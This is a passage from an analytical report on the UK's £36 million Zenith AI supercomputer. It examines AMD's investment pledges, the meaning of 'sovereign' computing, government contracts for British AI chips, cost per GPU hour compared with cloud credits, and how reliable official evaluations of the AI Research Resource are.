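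This is a good argument for public computers, but it doesn't favour any particular chip maker. Researchers who had already downloaded an open model to either Zenith or Isambard-AI could have kept using it.

### What did AMD promise in June 2026?

AMD announced at London Tech Week on 8 June that it "plans to invest up to" £2 billion in the UK over five years. The announcement gives no minimum, timetable or breakdown, so AMD could spend far less and still meet its stated plan (AMD, 2026). The announcement's opening summary omits the words "up to".

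The named projects are fairly modest. AMD and Imperial College London will collaborate on scientific computing and "intend to explore" ways to adapt AI models to AMD's hardware. AMD and Oriole Networks, a British start-up that connects chips using light, are working on a test system for running AI models. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* that AMD will also take direct stakes in British start-ups.

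AMD included Zenith and Sunrise in the same announcement, although the British government and its agencies paid for both. It is unclear whether AMD counts any of its support for those machines towards the £2 billion.

Private investment that week did not clearly favour AMD over Nvidia either. Dina reports that the cloud company Nebius promised about £1.7 billion for British data centres with Nvidia equipment. Nvidia had already promised £2 billion for British start-ups in 2025.

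On 10 June, the day of Zenith's launch, AMD, Dell and the University of Cambridge announced plans to establish a Sovereign AI Innovation Lab (SAIL). The university's Research Computing Services will host it. Companies, hospitals and public bodies are meant to use the lab to test AI systems, including ones that handle confidential data. The university says the lab will also support a British open-source software environment for AI. The partners don't seem to have published a budget or an opening date.

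In its article about the lab, AMD (2026) promises "open and interoperable" infrastructure that gives organisations "long-term choice", but also says the infrastructure will run on AMD's hardware and ROCm. The lab would have to run the same work on another company's chips to show that users have a choice, and AMD doesn't mention any plan to do so.

By early December 2026, the main commitments stood as follows:

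| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zenith | £36 million | Built and in use |
| AMD's investment in the UK | Up to £2 billion over five years | Planned, no published breakdown |
| Sovereign AI Innovation Lab | Not published | Planned |
| Novel chips from three British companies | £146.8 million | Contracts announced |
| More specialised chips for the AIRR | £250 million | Planned |
| Test supercomputer at Durham | £9.8 million | Funding announced |

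### What does "sovereign" mean?

The organisations involved use "sovereign" in several ways. AMD uses it for AI infrastructure in the UK, including Zenith and Sunrise, even though their chips are American. Paul Calleja, who directs Cambridge's computing service, used it to mean that Sunrise is dedicated to a national mission.

DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) uses "sovereign capability" mainly to mean British strength in designing important technologies. The department says it won't try to reproduce the whole global supply chain and will continue to buy from foreign companies. When an MP asked about "sovereign compute capacity", Narayan (2025, in *ICT*) answered by describing the government's plans for more computers. By June 2026, according to Hazell, he was defining sovereignty as having enough leverage for the UK to make its own choices about important technologies.

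Zenith is sovereign in that it is in the UK and serves public purposes. It does little for British chip design, and it gives the UK more leverage only if it makes the government a stronger buyer. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah (2026) wrote to Narayan in March asking for clearer answers on technology sovereignty, beginning with the power and democratic accountability of big technology companies. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia spreads public money between two such companies, but it gives Parliament no more control over either.

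### Is the government buying British chips?

The government's most direct attempt to reduce its dependence on foreign chip makers is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready. A young company can use the promise to persuade investors and manufacturers that it will have a customer. DSIT raised the budget from £100 million to £150 million in June and planned to choose the suppliers that summer.

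The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announces contracts worth £146.8 million, awarded in December to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Fractile and OLIX are developing chips for inference. Lumai, an Oxford company, does some of the calculations with light, which it hopes will use less energy.

The contracts are worth just under 20 per cent of the £750 million budget for the next AIRR machine. According to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026), the government has not disclosed how the three companies will divide the money, and wider sales will depend on compatible software, reliable equipment and enough manufacturing capacity.

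A chip designed in Britain can still depend on a foreign factory. DSIT acknowledges that only a few places in the world can make the most advanced chips and that small companies struggle to get access to them. Ownership can also move abroad, as it did in 2024, when Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, an earlier British AI chip company. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government hopes its orders will keep firms from leaving for the United States. The government doesn't seem to have said whether the contracts restrict a future sale of the firms.

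Ministers have also changed their emphasis. On 8 June, DSIT told Parliament in a written answer that it chose suppliers for value, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers". Six months later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026) listed the chip contracts under "Buying British" and said the wider plan would reduce reliance on overseas technology. It also announced the Durham supercomputer, where British companies will be able to demonstrate their hardware on real AI work.

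### What does variety cost?

Every new type of chip needs its own drivers, compilers, user guide and trained support staff. If a support team maintains 50 common programs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, it has 100 versions to test after each major update, and the British chips will add more. DSIT is asking organisations that want to host the next machine how they would install, test and operate unfamiliar hardware. The machine's design includes a software layer to make the different chips work together.

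Users have to spend time adapting their code to AMD chips, which is especially hard for small companies without a specialist programmer. If DSIT had instead bought more Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI, existing users could have run larger jobs with the code they already had. Most Gateway projects are too small to have benefited from that, but the largest ones might have.

No public study seems to have compared these costs with the savings from competition, but a rough calculation suggests that buying a second type of chip makes more financial sense for large orders. If supporting it takes five extra engineers at £100,000 a year each, that adds £2.5 million over five years. To cover this, competition would have to save about 7 per cent of Zenith's £36 million, but less than 1 per cent of the £350 million that DSIT has set aside for established hardware and the data centre.

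## Was the £36 million well spent?

The government seems to have bought Zenith at a reasonable price. If the machine is busy 70 per cent of the time for five years, each GPU hour will have cost the public about £2, or £2.75 including electricity. Whether the research will be worth that is much less certain. The official evaluation of the AIRR covers only the two older machines, and a companion report's estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 spent is for British AI computing in general.

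### What does an hour on Zenith cost?

Zenith seems to have 576 GPUs, so the £36 million works out to £62,500 per GPU, including its share of everything else the money paid for. If a GPU ran nonstop for five years, or 43,800 hours, it would cost £1.43 an hour.

No shared supercomputer manages that. Operators take machines down for maintenance, and GPUs sit idle while the scheduler gathers enough of them for a large job. Dawn lost nine days to the June heatwave, and the electrical work planned for December could take up to eight more. Those two interruptions alone could add up to nearly 5 per cent of the year. At 70 per cent use, Zenith's cost rises to £2.04 an hour. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

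| Assumptions | Cost per GPU hour used |
|---|---|
| 576 GPUs, five years, constant use | £1.43 |
| 576 GPUs, five years, 70% use | £2.04 |
| 672 GPUs (as in Sunrise), five years, 70% use | £1.75 |
| 576 GPUs, four years, 70% use | £2.55 |
| 576 GPUs, five years, 70% use, plus electricity | £2.75 |

The last row is based on an electricity bill of about £2.5 million a year. That is the bill if Zenith draws a constant megawatt, the data centre needs another 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and electricity costs 25p per kilowatt-hour. This row may count some costs twice, because the £36 million probably includes UKRI's money for running costs. None of the rows includes anything the university spent on the building.

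At £2.04 an hour, a full Gateway award costs the public about £20,000 and a full Rapid Access award about £41,000.

Zenith compares well with the other public machines. Sunrise, with its extra CPU servers and storage, cost about £67,000 per GPU. The government assigned £225 million to Isambard-AI, or £10.4 million per AI exaflop, while Zenith cost about £6.2 million per AI exaflop. Much of that 40 per cent saving comes from buying later, when chips were better, and Isambard-AI's budget probably also had to cover a new data centre. For 64-bit simulations there is almost no saving, since both machines cost roughly £1 million per petaflop.

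### Would cloud credits have been cheaper?

Whether renting would have been cheaper than owning Zenith depends on how busy the machine is and on the price of a cloud GPU, which varies widely with the provider and the length of the contract. Zenith costs about £48.5 million over five years, including electricity. If a cloud company charged £3 an hour for the same chip, Zenith would be cheaper as long as it was busy at least 64 per cent of the time. At £4 an hour, 48 per cent would be enough. At £2, it would have to be busy 96 per cent of the time, and the government would have done better to rent.

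The same test works for other chips if their prices are adjusted for speed. Nvidia's H100 has about 39 per cent of the MI355X's rated speed for AI, so renting H100s would be better value than a Zenith that was 70 per cent busy only if each cost less than about £1.10 an hour.

A fair comparison would use the cloud price for a long contract, because buying Zenith committed the government for about five years. A start-up that rents a few GPUs for a week pays much more per hour. Cloud companies also have to buy chips, pay for electricity and make a profit, so they should struggle to undercut a busy public machine. The largest might manage it, because they buy chips in enormous quantities and can build where electricity is cheap.

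Credits have advantages besides price. Officials can buy fewer when demand falls, while idle hours on Zenith can't be recovered. Credits are also available sooner. For the government's 2026 cloud pilot, *Cloud access call* gives 24 July as the application deadline and August as the expected start of project setup, a much shorter wait than for Zenith. Users could also state a preferred cloud provider, so a team with CUDA code wouldn't have to adapt it to AMD's chips.

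£36 million would pay for 90 grants at the pilot's maximum of £400,000. At £2.75 an hour, each would buy about 145,000 GPU hours, more than 14 times the Gateway limit and close to the largest award on the old Innovator route. Cambridge currently offers nothing for projects of that size. But cloud users may also have to pay for storage and for moving data out, and many would need the same help with their programs as Zenith's users. The credits would also leave no hardware behind, whereas Zenith may keep working after its fifth year.

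Credits make the most sense for small firms with irregular needs and for large projects that would crowd everyone else off Zenith. For hundreds of university projects that can queue, a public machine is probably cheaper if Cambridge keeps it busy.

### What did the official evaluation find?

The government hired London Economics for £265,224 in February 2025 to evaluate the AIRR. According to DSIT's contract announcement, *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025), the consultants were to assess whether the programme had improved access to computing and whether this had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

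The evaluation covered only the first machines at Cambridge and Bristol, and its contract ended on 30 March 2026, ten weeks before Zenith's launch. It therefore can't show what Zenith has achieved, but it is still the best available evidence on whether this kind of programme works.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results in November 2026, and they are favourable. Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, which typically takes several years. The comparison with other public projects is fair, but both machines opened later than the government had promised.

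The consultants counted the 414 university projects and also surveyed users. The vast majority said the benefits of the AIRR outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. The staff who run the machines had gained skills, and universities and companies found it easier to work together.

Salmon's summary mentions no findings about safer AI, one of the programme's aims. It also doesn't give the number of people who answered the survey or the response rate.

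### Can users judge whether it was worth the money?

Users can say whether the AIRR was worth their time, but that doesn't show whether it was worth the public's money. Suppose a researcher spends a week applying for a Gateway award and adapting her program. If the results save her a month of work, she will truthfully say that the benefits outweighed the effort. But a month of her time may be worth £6,000, and the award cost the public £20,000.

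The response rate matters too. Suppose the AIRR had 300 users, 100 answered and 40 of those reported an innovation. The true share of users with an innovation could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of the other 200 had produced one, to 80 per cent, if all of them had. People with a success to report are probably more likely to reply, and anyone who hopes for another free award has a reason to be positive.

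The answers are still useful evidence, because users know better than anyone what they could do before and after they got access. The two-fifths figure is also believable, since people who only wanted to please the funder would presumably have claimed innovations more often. Deciding what counts is harder, because "new innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a medical device to a slightly faster program.

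Even an accurate count of innovations wouldn't show how many were due to the AIRR. Some users would have found other computers, and good researchers tend to produce new things wherever they work. To measure the AIRR's effect, an evaluator needs to know what happened to similar people who didn't get access, but the two-fifths figure covers only people who did. The government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises officials to plan early for a clear baseline (a record of how things stood beforehand) and discusses experimental methods for measuring impact.

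UKRI could use the partly random draw for Gateway awards to run something close to an experiment at little cost. Winners and losers should be similar on average, apart from the priority for new users, which an evaluator could allow for. The difference in their papers, products and funding two years later would be a good estimate of what access had added. The main complication is that losers can apply again, and many would eventually get time on a machine, which would shrink the difference.

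The government has taken a step in this direction in the cloud pilot by expecting unsuccessful applicants to answer surveys and give interviews too. However, it planned to choose only about 20 projects, a small sample, and to select them by score unless there were far too many applications. Firms with the highest scores would probably have done better than the others even without the credits.

The follow-up was also short. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI's full system admitted its first real users in August 2025, less than eight months before the evaluation contract ended. A project that began that August might have a draft paper by March, but a new drug or a profitable company would take years. The short follow-up probably makes the AIRR look less useful than it is. It could also make the programme look better than it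 is, since some of the innovations that users reported will fail.

### Does £1 of public computing return £6?

The £6 figure comes from a companion report on the economic returns from British spending on AI computing as a whole. Salmon gives it as the central estimate, but does not give a range or estimate what would have happened without the spending. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists a £214,422.50 award to London Economics in December 2025 for a framework to quantify the benefits of investment in AI computing. The companion report is probably the result. If so, London Economics had less than four months to produce it, and Isambard-AI had been fully open for less than a year, so most of the £6 must be a forecast.

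*The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026), by the same consultancy, London Economics, puts the return on Edinburgh's national scientific machine even higher, at £8.30 for every £1.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of building the machine | £100 million |
| Research funding for the work done on it | £400 million |
| Benefits from academic research | £3.7 billion |
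| Benefits from spinout companies, new products and trained staff | About £517 million |

Almost nine-tenths of the benefits come from academic research, when companies use what universities discover or do more research of their own because of it. These effects are real but hard to trace. The other benefits are easier to observe, but alone they would return only about £1.03 for every £1 of cost.

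One way to value academic research is to multiply its cost by a number from earlier studies. King's College London did this in an assessment of its own economic impact in 2020–21, and concluded that every £1 million of research produced £6.3 million of extra output across the economy. The Archer2 evaluation and the companion report may have used other methods. But if the £6 does come mostly from a multiplier like this, it reflects the average value of British university research. New microscopes or more PhD places would score about as well, so the figure would support spending on science in general but give little reason to choose a supercomputer.

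The Innovation Research Caucus' *Evidencing the economic, societal and scientific benefits of UK Research and Innovation* (2026) says that what UKRI achieves is hard to measure, partly because indirect effects are hard to attribute. It argues that better evidence will depend on linking UKRI's own records with data on patents, business performance and education.

The return also depends on what researchers would have done otherwise. UKRI's *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation, Nov 2025* compares Archer2 with two such scenarios. If a team would have rented GPUs anyway, the AIRR saved it some money but produced no extra science. If the team would have used a slower local machine, the benefit is the time saved. The UK government justifies the programme by citing an "acute under-provision" of specialised public computing, which implies that many teams had no good alternative. However,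 Technopolis found that almost half of users have access to local or private clusters.

In the programme's defence, an estimated £6 of benefits for every £1 spent leaves a lot of room for error. The AIRR would have paid for itself even if five-sixths of those benefits would have happened without it.

The sixfold return in the Archer2 study, though, was on the machine and the research funding together, and the machine accounted for only a fifth of the costs, so it would be a mistake to multiply £36 million by six and credit Zenith with £216 million. An average return can also overstate the value of adding more capacity, because the most promising projects can go to the first public machine, leaving less promising ones for the next.

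London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient, which raises a serious concern about Zenith, because more GPUs would have added little if nobody was short of computing time. But the finding covers a period before Zenith opened, and start-ups have since asked for more hours than Isambard-AI can supply. Buying a supercomputer takes so long that the government had to order Zenith before the shortage was obvious.

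### Would a larger Isambard-AI or more staff have been better?

Isambard-AI originally cost about £41,000 per chip. At that price, £36 million would have bought about 870 more chips, making the machine 16 per cent larger and adding 3.5 AI exaflops, compared with Zenith's estimated 5.8. To match Zenith, Bristol would have had to buy and install the same chips for about £24,600 each. It might have got fairly close to that price, because it already had the building and staff.

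It would also have needed more electricity. STFC's *Isambard-AI*, a set of design slides from 2023, gives the machine's power as about 5 megawatts, so 16 per cent more chips would draw roughly another 0.8 megawatts. In practice, Bristol would probably have chosen a newer Nvidia chip than the one it bought in 2023, and the price comparison with Zenith could have been much closer.

Expanding Isambard-AI would have suited CUDA users. But Nvidia's newer chips are relatively slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so it would have been worse for the simulation users whose programme apparently paid for more than half of Zenith. It would also have put almost all of the AIRR's capacity in one place, since Dawn was the only other machine. The case for Cambridge is reasonable, but it depends more on having a second site and supporting simulations than on the number of AI exaflops.

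Some of the money would have been better spent on more support staff. Ten engineers at £100,000 a year each would cost £5 million over five years. The same sum would buy 80 more GPUs at Zenith's price, an increase of 14 per cent. The engineers would therefore be the better use of the money if they helped users get at least 14 per cent more work out of Zenith's existing GPUs.

That seems achievable, at least at first. A beginner who reserves eight GPUs but accidentally uses only four wastes half the award, and an engineer might find the mistake in an afternoon. Engineers could also write ready-made scripts that avoid the torchrun fault, which would help every team that wants to use more than one node.

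Each additional engineer would help less, because the first few would fix the most common problems. The entire £36 million would pay for 72 engineers for five years, far more than a machine of Zenith's size could need. Cambridge might struggle to hire even ten, since AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. Some of UKRI's contribution already goes to expert support, but neither UKRI nor Cambridge seems to have said how many people it pays for.
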